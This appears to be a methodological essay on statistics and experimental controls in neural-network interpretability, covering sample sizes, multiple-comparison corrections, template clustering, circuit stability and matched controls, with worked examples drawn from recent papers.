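Measuring each prompt repeatedly helps less. Suppose a researcher corrupts prompts with random noise, and half the variance in scores comes from the draw of noise. Averaging ten draws for each prompt would cut the requirement from 98 prompts to 54. More draws could never cut it below 49, because the other half of the variance comes from differences between prompts.

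### Comparing 144 heads

At the usual threshold, a study of 144 heads that do not differ between the categories will still find about seven that seem to. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 144 heads it becomes 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and a difference has to be 3.58 standard errors from zero to pass, instead of 1.96. The 98 examples become

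2 × (3.58 + 0.84)²/0.4² ≈ 244.

The number of examples needed rises slowly after that. Correcting for all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small involves about 225 times as many comparisons but raises the requirement only to about 400 examples.

Other corrections can require fewer examples. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/144, the next against 0.05/143, and so on, so it finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. If ten heads really differ and all ten pass, its threshold for each is about 0.0035, and roughly 177 examples are enough. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

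### Stopping when the result looks good

These numbers apply only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who tests for a difference at five equally spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive, rather than 5 per cent.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals for patching scores that allow for such checks. The starting point is an interval for a fixed sample, which assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. To estimate a mean to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, a researcher needs

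n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Asiaee's formula requires 185 examples for a margin of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual formula requires only 16, because it uses the measured spread while Asiaee's allows for the largest possible spread. An interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results as examples are added is wider still. Its simplest form has a margin of about 0.2 after 185 examples and needs about 890 to reach 0.1. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the measured spread reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

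Asiaee clips patching scores, setting negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This can create a difference between categories. Suppose a head has no effect and its scores scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one category and 0.3 in the other. After clipping, the means are about 0.04 and 0.12. A researcher comparing categories should rescale the scores to a wider range instead of setting the negative ones to 0.

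### Five templates are about sixteen prompts

Researchers often produce hundreds of prompts by putting different names and objects into a few templates. Prompts from one template share its length, grammar and word order, so their scores tend to be alike. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety tests of language models. With 100 prompts from each of five templates and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 500 prompts are worth about 16 independent ones.

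| Templates | Prompts per template | Independent prompts they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 |
| 50 | 10 | 135 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

Adding prompts to the same five templates barely helps, because even a million prompts would provide less information than 17 independent examples. A category needs at least 30 templates to match 98 independent examples at this correlation, or 37 if each template supplies ten prompts.

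The correlation between related examples varies widely across datasets, so researchers have to measure it. Miller compared standard errors that account for related questions with ones that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for them made the standard error three times as large, so the questions gave about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 10 per cent larger.

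The problem also arises when a model answers the same prompt many times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks inside models for the source of broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. For one of its measurements, the study groups the rows of data by prompt, because treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

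Five templates are also too few for the standard method of correcting the error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5 per cent error rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. With five templates, the researcher can instead calculate the difference between categories within each template and treat the five differences as the data. The mean difference then has to be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant, because five values give a poor estimate of their spread.

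That analysis requires both categories to use the same templates, which is good practice anyway. Anything that raises all the scores in a template then cancels out of the difference between the categories. The remaining uncertainty comes from the feature mattering more in some templates than in others.

### Stimuli as a sample

Psychologists have debated the same problem for decades. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised language studies that treated their test words as if they were the only words of interest. In seminar slides, Schuurman (2011) summarises Clark's point that the words and sentences in an experiment are a sample of all those the researcher could have used.

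Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the problem of generalising from a few examples with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports that a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The data could be the same, but the second title needs evidence that the result would hold for other nouns and verbs. In 63 of 100 randomly chosen experiments, the researchers had used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. When Westfall and colleagues reanalysed a range of datasets, they found that the standard method, which treats stimuli as fixed effects, had inflated most test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent.

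Adding participants made the problem worse. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for those differences cut the standardised effect by 17 per cent with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67 per cent with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants averages out differences between people but not differences between stimuli. Similarly, running the same 16 prompts through more models or more training runs makes the result more certain for those prompts, but not for others.

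Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) replied to Clark's critique in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*. They argued that matching or counterbalancing items can control their variability, so researchers don't always need to analyse subjects and items separately. Using the same templates in both categories is a control of this kind. It removes general differences between templates, but if the feature's effect depends on the template, five templates still give only five estimates of that effect.

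Sampling error disappears when the prompts cover every member of the category. A claim about how a model handles the seven days of the week in one fixed sentence needs only seven prompts, one for each day. The same seven prompts would be a small sample for a claim about words for time.

### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit is a set of edges, so the formula for a difference between means does not apply to it. Researchers can instead extract the circuit repeatedly and measure how much the results overlap. Méloux and colleagues did this by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement. Each resampled dataset is the same size as the original but contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts, some of them repeated.

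They drew 100 such datasets for each model and task and extracted a circuit from each with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the sensitivity over many steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. The overall mean Jaccard index of 0.561 hides large differences. (GPT-2 small's figure for the first task is missing from the published breakdown.)

| Model | Completing a range of years | Indirect object identification | Subject–verb agreement |
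|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, with a mean index of 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts had a mean of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. The three averages are not quite comparable, because the paraphrase test left out the subject–verb agreement task. On the five model–task combinations that all three tests covered, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

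For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts under bootstrap resampling but on only 15 per cent with new datasets. This gap is surprising, since a new dataset of the same size should contain about as much sampling noise as a resampled one. The datasets probably differed in other ways.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit needs a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples to be called stable. Only one of the eight results in the table passes. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share eight-ninths of their edges. This test is harsh for tiny circuits, because replacing one edge of seven lowers the index to 0.75, and several of the circuits extracted from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for indirect object identification had six or seven edges. The index also gives every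 edge equal weight, so a circuit can fail even if its core edges stay the same and only peripheral ones change. And circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, as the rare-word and common-word circuits in Pythia mostly were.

Using more examples does not remove variation caused by the method. For the task of completing a range of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two sets of EAP-IG options gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, although their error rates were similar (19 and 20 per cent). A researcher comparing two categories therefore needs to use the same settings for both, and should check that the difference remains when the settings change.

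### A steadier way to score edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to how EAP-IG weights its steps. The method moves the input from corrupted to clean in equal steps and measures the output's sensitivity to an edge at each one. It gives every step the same weight, although the edge's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. The paper's method, CEAP, weights each step by the change in the edge's activation.

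Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in a first step, where the output's sensitivity is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in a second step, where the sensitivity is 0. The edge raised the output by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. CEAP gives the edge a score of 1.8, while EAP-IG gives it 0.5 × 2 = 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the contributions of several branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, and that EAP-IG sometimes does not.

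To test stability, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, extracted a circuit from each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they did not consistently reproduce the full model's behaviour any better. CEAP can reduce noise from the approximation but not variation among the prompts, so a study still needs enough prompts.

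### Different wordings, different edges

Wu and colleagues also extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

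This result may be consistent with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing edges and did not paraphrase the subject–verb task. Averaging can produce a similar circuit each time even if the model uses different edges for individual prompts in the dataset.

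A transfer test is needed to show that templates use different mechanisms, because low overlap between their circuits does not establish it. Wu and colleagues describe such a test for two prompts whose circuits had an overlap of 0.126. The first began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct kind of verb a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong kind, but with the first prompt's circuit, the wrong kind led by 22 points. Transfer mostly worked in the other direction. On the first prompt, the correct kind led by 26 points with the second prompt's circuit, compared with 35 for the full model. Because this is a single pair chosen as an illustration, it shows that transfer sometimes fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

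A thousand prompts from one template can establish a circuit only for that template. A claim about subject–verb agreement in general requires many templates, and a claim that rare nouns use a different circuit from common nouns requires testing both on the same templates.

### When one prompt has a score of 20

A circuit that matches the full model well on average can score terribly on single prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. Their score, unfaithfulness, is

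|1 − (change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output)|,

where the change is from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and 0 is perfect. If the model's output changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's output changes by only 0.002 and the circuit's by 0.042, it is 20, although the circuit is slightly closer to the model than before.

Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the model's output barely changed. This held even when they extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor fit between the average circuit and an unusual prompt cannot be the main cause. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

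They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. For the two prompts above, the average of the separate scores is about 10, while the pooled score is 0.02. But the pooled score understates the circuit's error, because the circuit fell short by 0.05 on one prompt and overshot by 0.04 on the other, and these errors nearly cancel. Adding the absolute errors before dividing gives 0.18, which describes this circuit's error better.

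Patching scores have the same weakness because they also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. In a category of 14 pairs, 13 scores of 0.2 and one of 5 have a mean of 0.54. A researcher should look for pairs with tiny gaps before calculating a standard deviation, or the sample-size formula will give an absurd answer. Méloux and colleagues did not divide the edge effects they measured by the model's total change, so small denominators do not explain why those effects varied.

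### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about stability instead of a measurement of it. Their method can be used with any extraction method:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random with probability p, and extract a circuit from what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
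3. Certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per category, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. An edited image can affect only the 40 per cent of runs that include it. A component that appeared in more than 95 per cent of the runs must therefore still appear in more than 55 per cent after the edit, so it keeps its majority. The 1,000 runs only estimate these shares, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

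The proof guarantees that the majority survives an edit, but it doesn't guarantee the 95 per cent. After an edit, a new run of the method could abstain on a component it had certified before, or certify one on which it had abstained. No certified component will change from included to excluded or the reverse, but this is a weaker guarantee than the whole circuit staying the same.

Certification improved the circuits. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on three tasks with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. In an image classifier, accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent with about half as many components. Saving each example's score and reusing it keeps the computing time low, so that 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one, instead of 1,000 times as long.

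Certifying a circuit for more edits (a larger r) takes more examples, because the method has to delete more of the data. With 50 images, accuracy fell sharply once r rose above about 3, and the method abstained on half to three-quarters of the components. With 1,000 images, circuits certified for 59 edits did better than uncertified ones. For language tasks, Anani and colleagues report values of r from 8 to 59 with only 100 prompts, but the highest values use a deletion probability of p = 0.99. A run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs should keep none, so the certificate depends partly on what the method does with an empty dataset.

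Certification also cannot remove a confound that most of the examples share. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile shows water, a component that detects water will appear in nearly every run and be certified.

### What a small category can support

Fourteen examples are too few to detect a modest difference between categories, but enough to show that an effect exists. If patching a head changes the model's answer on one pair, the head matters on that pair, which disproves the claim that it never matters. If patching changes the answer on all 14 pairs, and these are an independent random sample, the head matters on at least 77 per cent of such inputs, with 95 per cent confidence. Finding no changes in 14 pairs is less useful, because that result is compatible with a head that matters on up to 23 per cent of inputs.

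A small category can also provide a pilot estimate if the researcher reports an interval. For 14 independent scores with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42. Asiaee's formula for a fixed sample, which doesn't use the measured spread, gives a margin of ±0.36, so the researcher can conclude very little without some assumption about how the scores vary.

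The pilot's standard deviation is uncertain too. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.2 from 14 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.32. If the formula gives 98 examples per category, the number needed could be anywhere from 52 to 255, so a cautious researcher will plan for more than 98.

A small category can supply a hypothesis. A researcher can use the 14 pairs to search all 144 heads, pick the one that looks most specific to the feature, and write down the prediction before collecting new data. The follow-up study then tests one head instead of 144, so it needs 98 new examples per category instead of 244.

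## What a matched control must hold constant

A study with 98 examples per category can measure a difference well without identifying its cause. A head may score higher on sentences with "not" because those sentences are longer, because the head matters for every sentence, or because any intervention in its layer does damage. Each control tests one alternative explanation, so most studies need several controls.

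| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The categories differ in some other property | Minimal pairs, matching or stratifying |
| The analysis finds a difference between any two groups | Shuffled category labels |
| Disturbing any similar components would do the same | Random components matched in layer, number and activation size |
| The component supplies the same signal on every input | Activations from other inputs of the same kind |
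| The component matters just as much without the feature | The same intervention on matched inputs without the feature |
| The patching code itself changes the output | Replacing an activation with itself |

The last control, running patches that should change nothing, takes almost no extra work. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ran four of these alongside every real patch.

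### Inputs that differ only in the feature

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature, such as a sentence with and without "not". Minimal pairs are especially useful because they also hold constant properties that researchers did not think to list.

In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test which parts of the brain respond to 260 visual concepts. They generated pictures of each concept, then edited some of them to remove only that concept. They also generated pictures of related concepts, such as a beach or a wave for surfing. A model trained on brain scans predicted the brain's response to each picture. Over 70 per cent of the regions they had chosen for strong activation did not respond more to the concept than to the edited and related pictures. A region that earlier work had linked to surfing probably responds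 to water, people or body pose.

Choosing regions by specificity instead cut the failures from 73 to 23 per cent of concepts. But the method identified no region for many concepts, and 37 per cent of the regions it did identify still failed. The test is also strict because it compares each picture with whichever of about ten edits activates the region most, so a region can fail even if it responds more to the concept than to a typical edit.

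Researchers cannot make a common word rare by editing it, so Makou and colleagues matched their words on length. Matching controls only the properties researchers choose to match, and often only roughly. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) compared correctly arranged images with scrambled ones, but scrambling also changed some simpler image properties. The study therefore repeated the comparison on images that met its matching rule and on images that did not, and it tried tolerances half and twice as wide. All the effects stayed above zero, so poor matching is unlikely to explain them, although differences within the well-matched set could still contribute.

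### Shuffled labels

A researcher shuffles the category labels at random, recalculates the difference between the categories, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real difference is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the analysis would have found a difference that large between randomly chosen groups.

Shuffling all the labels does not detect a confound. In the earlier example of rare and common words, word length caused the entire difference of 0.15. A full shuffle breaks the link between category and length as well as the link with rarity, so the shuffled differences centre on zero and 0.15 looks like an effect of rarity. The researcher should shuffle labels only among words of the same length. Each category then keeps its share of long words, so the shuffled differences centre on 0.15 and the apparent effect of rarity disappears.

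With minimal pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within each pair. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03.

### A criterion that the controls also met

In *DiRGeo*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) studied how image models' activations move as a picture gradually changes, for instance when a bus enters the frame. They trained small networks to recognise the usual direction of this movement, then asked whether the networks depended on the object categories in their training pictures.

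The researchers split 80 categories in half in five different ways and retrained the networks on one half each time. For each split, they measured how much accuracy fell on the excluded categories and subtracted the fall on the retained ones. If accuracy fell by 10 points on excluded categories and 2 on retained ones, the category effect was 8 points. Before looking at the results, they decided to count an effect if its mean across the splits was positive and it was positive in at least four of the five.

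Four of the processes studied used a real object, which they inserted, enlarged, moved into the frame or recoloured. Five control processes used a blob or a scrambled or blurred object instead.

| Layers tested | Real-object cases that met the criterion | Control cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest four | 16 of 16 | 16 of 20 |
| All ten | 26 of 40 | 25 of 50 |

The criterion depends only on the sign of an effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Without the controls, the result of 16 out of 16 would have looked like proof that the deep layers depend on what the object is. In the deepest layers, inserting, growing and moving a real object had mean effects of 5.0 to 14.0 points, compared with −0.6 to 4.2 for the controls. Changing an object's colour met the criterion every time, but its effects of 2.4 to 4.1 points were no larger than those of some controls.

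Ahtesham and Zhong treat the comparison of sizes as descriptive because it was not the test they had planned. A better criterion would have required each effect to exceed its matched control's by a stated amount.

### One random set or ten

The usual control for components is to disturb the same number of random heads or neurons. These should come from the same layers as the components being tested, because some layers are more fragile than others. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows how misleading a single random set can be.

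Xu studied four tasks in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. The tasks included indirect object identification, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, and continuing a sequence such as the days of the week. Xu picked heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same to an equal number of other heads picked at random from the same layers, first with one random set and later with ten.

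The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven groups of five heads. The last column gives how many standard deviations the chosen heads' result is from the mean of the ten random sets, using the standard deviation of those sets.

| Model and heads | Chosen heads | One random set | Ten random sets, mean ± SD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, later year | −69 | under 1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | very large |
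| Pythia, S-inhibition | −33 | −6 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 3.9 |
| OLMoE, name movers | −18 | −0.6 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, S-inhibition | −32 | +5 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, sequences | −81 | −41 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.3 |
| OLMo, name movers | −17 | −11 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, sequences | −38 | −3 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 0.6 |

If results from random sets are normally distributed, a result must be about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean of ten such sets to pass the usual significance threshold. The first four groups pass and the last three do not.

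Xu writes that every result that was strong against one random set also held against all ten, but the sequence heads in Pythia are an exception. Removing them did 11 times as much damage as removing the single random set, but only 1.8 times as much as the average for the ten. Removing one of the ten sets cut accuracy by 73 points, nearly twice as much as removing the sequence heads. Xu attributes this to layer 0, where removing almost any five heads is destructive. That explanation fits OLMo, whose five sequence heads are all in layer 0, but Pythia's are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. Some of Pythia's random sets may have included heads that track the previous word, which Pythia also needs for this task.

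Removing OLMo's sequence heads took accuracy from 80.5 per cent to zero, so removing any other set of heads could not have lowered it further. A logit difference would still have shown which removal did more damage.

Xu reports ratios, which are unstable when the effect of the random sets is near zero. For the name movers in OLMoE, the ratio rose from 30 to 34 with ten random sets. But their mean effect is uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, so the true ratio could be as low as 4. The distance in standard deviations is a better summary.

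Ten sets are also too few for a rank-based test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 sets. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) knocked out 100 random sets of heads in each of four models, and none of the 400 had as large an effect as the heads it identified.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

A larger change to the activations does more damage whatever it represents, so a random direction should have the same length as the one it is compared with. Even with matched length, a random direction may affect the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points. Steering along the chosen direction raised the rate to 23.7 points above the random result, and reversing that direction lowered it to 17.8 points below. However, one random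 direction is little evidence of how much the results would vary across others.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared each effect with those of eight random directions and counted it only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from their mean. A test against zero would be too easy to pass, because with enough inputs almost any direction has an effect that differs significantly from zero. Adding inputs shrinks the standard error but not the spread among random directions.

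All these controls work only if the intervention changes the component it is meant to change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that was meant to remove one attention head but instead removed parts of many. An attention block calculates each head's output separately and then mixes the outputs, and the program set a slice of numbers to zero after the mixing. Its scores for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small correlated at only 0.06 with the correct scores, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

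### Neurons that passed every test but one

A component can beat random components because the model needs it switched on, even if it carries no information about the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a group of neurons like this.

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero, then measured the margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong options.

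| Intervention on 12 neurons | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the chosen neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set random neurons in the same layers to zero | 0% |
| Set the chosen neurons to zero on ten new questions | 24% |
| Give the chosen neurons their values from other capital questions | about 0% |

The neurons beat the random control and transferred to new questions. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly. Yet the neurons' activations barely changed between questions. A typical activation was 2.53, and a typical deviation from a neuron's own average was 0.12. Setting the activations to zero therefore removed a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried anything specific to a question.

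The result rules out a claim about Paris, but not a claim about capital questions in general. A neuron that detects capital questions would also have nearly the same activation on all ten. Testing the general claim requires activations from questions outside the category, such as two-option questions about rivers. If a component represents only the category, replacing its activations with values from other capital questions should have little effect on the model's output, but values from the river questions should change it.

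Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the three models tested prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

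In Qwen3-1.7B, patching these neurons lowered the margin by a median of 152 per cent on their own question but by only 18 per cent on other questions, so they did carry something specific. But when Yavuz controlled for content by copying activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85 per cent. A good part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

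The study used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and drew only one random set of neurons per question. More random sets would matter little for the main finding, because the chosen neurons passed that control anyway.

### The test for specificity

A feature-specific component should have a larger effect on inputs with the feature than on matched inputs without it, and this difference should be larger than it is for similar components:

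specificity = effect with the feature − effect on matched inputs without it.

The researcher calculates this for the chosen component and for many matched ones, then checks where the chosen one ranks among them. The matched components are needed because every component may score higher in one category, as happened with the basecaller.

In an invented example, a researcher suspects that a head handles negation. The researcher patches that head and 99 others from similar layers on sentences with "not" and on the same sentences without it.

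| | With "not" | Without "not" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen head | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Other heads, mean | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Other heads, highest in each column | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

On sentences with "not", none of the 99 other heads comes near 0.40, so the chosen head passes the random-head control with a p-value of 1/100. But if 20 of those 99 heads have a difference of 0.06 or more, the p-value for specificity is 21/100, and the chosen head fails that test. In that case, the head matters a great deal for sentences in general, but there is no good evidence that it matters more for negation.

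The test can also pass a head that isn't specific to the feature. Suppose the feature raises every head's score by a fifth. A head that scores 0.33 without the feature gains about 0.07, while a head that scores 0.04 gains less than 0.01. The stronger head then passes when compared with weak ones, even though the feature raises all their scores by the same proportion. The researcher should choose comparison heads with similar scores on the inputs without the feature, or compare ratios instead of differences.

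Huang reports a group of heads that passed the random-head control but failed the specificity test. The task was to repeat the fourth word of a list, and Huang picked the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects on 100 prompts. On 100 new prompts, removing these heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had an average drop that large, and neither did any of 1,000 sets matched by layer.

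Huang then subtracted the same heads' average effect on addition problems. The remaining difference was 0.139, and about 8 per cent of random sets produced a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27 per cent of random sets matched it. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, passed, with a difference of 0.492 that no random set reached.

Addition is a poor match for copying words. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so a lower probability for the correct sum may not mean that any working ability was damaged. Huang also compared the chosen heads' specificity only with that of heads from anywhere in the model, although four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers. Word lists without a repetition would be closer to the copying prompts, and heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

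Li and Subramani give an example of a pass. They removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, this destroyed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, it damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

### Matching away the feature

Matching can remove part of the feature being studied. If a researcher matched homopolymers with other DNA on how long the current stays flat, the comparison would exclude most of what makes a homopolymer hard to read. A component that handles long flat signals would show no difference, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to homopolymers.

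Matching on a property that the feature causes can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose a head's score is 0.20 higher on rare words than on common ones. The difference falls to 0.12 after matching on word length, and to 0.02 after also matching on the model's confidence. Rarity does not cause length, so 0.12 is the better estimate of the effect of rarity. The model is probably less confident because the words are rare, so 0.02 estimates only the part of the effect that does not come through confidence.

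A researcher can't decide which properties to match from statistics alone. For each matched property, the paper should explain why it is a rival explanation and not a part or a result of the feature. The paper should also report the difference after each step of matching, so that a reader who disagrees about one property can use the figure from before that step.

### Confounds nobody listed

No list of properties to match is complete. Golbari and colleagues acknowledge that their regions may be specific only compared with the alternatives they tested. A minimal pair reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since adding "not" also makes a sentence one word longer. Adding a different short word, such as "now", to the comparison sentence would make the two sentences the same number of words.

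A researcher can at least calculate how strong an unlisted confound would have to be. If a property changes the score by the same amount in both categories, the false difference it creates is

gap between the categories in how common the property is × its effect on the score.

Suppose a property is 30 percentage points more common in one category than in the other. To explain a difference of 0.15 between their scores, the property would have to change the score by 0.5. If the strongest known property changes it by 0.1, an unknown property with five times that effect is unlikely. If the difference is only 0.02, an effect of 0.07 would be enough to explain it, and the researcher should be much more cautious.

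### Matched inputs and natural ones

Matched inputs can also be strange in ways that a component might respond to. An edited picture may contain odd shadows, and a sentence with one word replaced may sound wrong. Golbari and colleagues inspected the remaining failures and found that many involved concepts such as sky, reflections and contrasts in lighting. Often the image generator had failed to leave the concept out of a picture meant to lack it.

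It is best to report results on matched and natural inputs side by side. Natural inputs show whether a difference exists in the data the model normally handles, and matched inputs show whether the feature explains it. If a head's difference is 0.20 on natural inputs and 0.18 on matched ones, neither the dataset's composition nor the strangeness of the matched inputs is likely to explain much of it. If the difference falls to 0.02 on matched inputs, composition probably explains most of it, unless the matching removed part of the feature. If the difference is large only on matched inputs, the researcher should check for artefacts.

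Researchers also need to report the inputs they could not match, because the result does not cover them. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports how many of the attempted inputs were matched, and calculates its before-and-after averages on the same matched inputs. Without such counts, a reader cannot tell whether a result covers most of a category or a small and unusual part of it.

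### What to report for each category

- The number of inputs, the number of independent sources (such as templates or DNA reads), and how many inputs the researcher tried and failed to match.
- The share of inputs with each property that could affect the score, before and after matching.
- The mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the typical gap between clean and corrupted outputs.
- The same scores for matched random components, with the number of random sets and the spread between them.
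- The effect of activations taken from other inputs in the category, and from matched inputs outside it.
- The results on natural and matched inputs, each with the difference from the other category, its confidence interval and its rank among the matched components.
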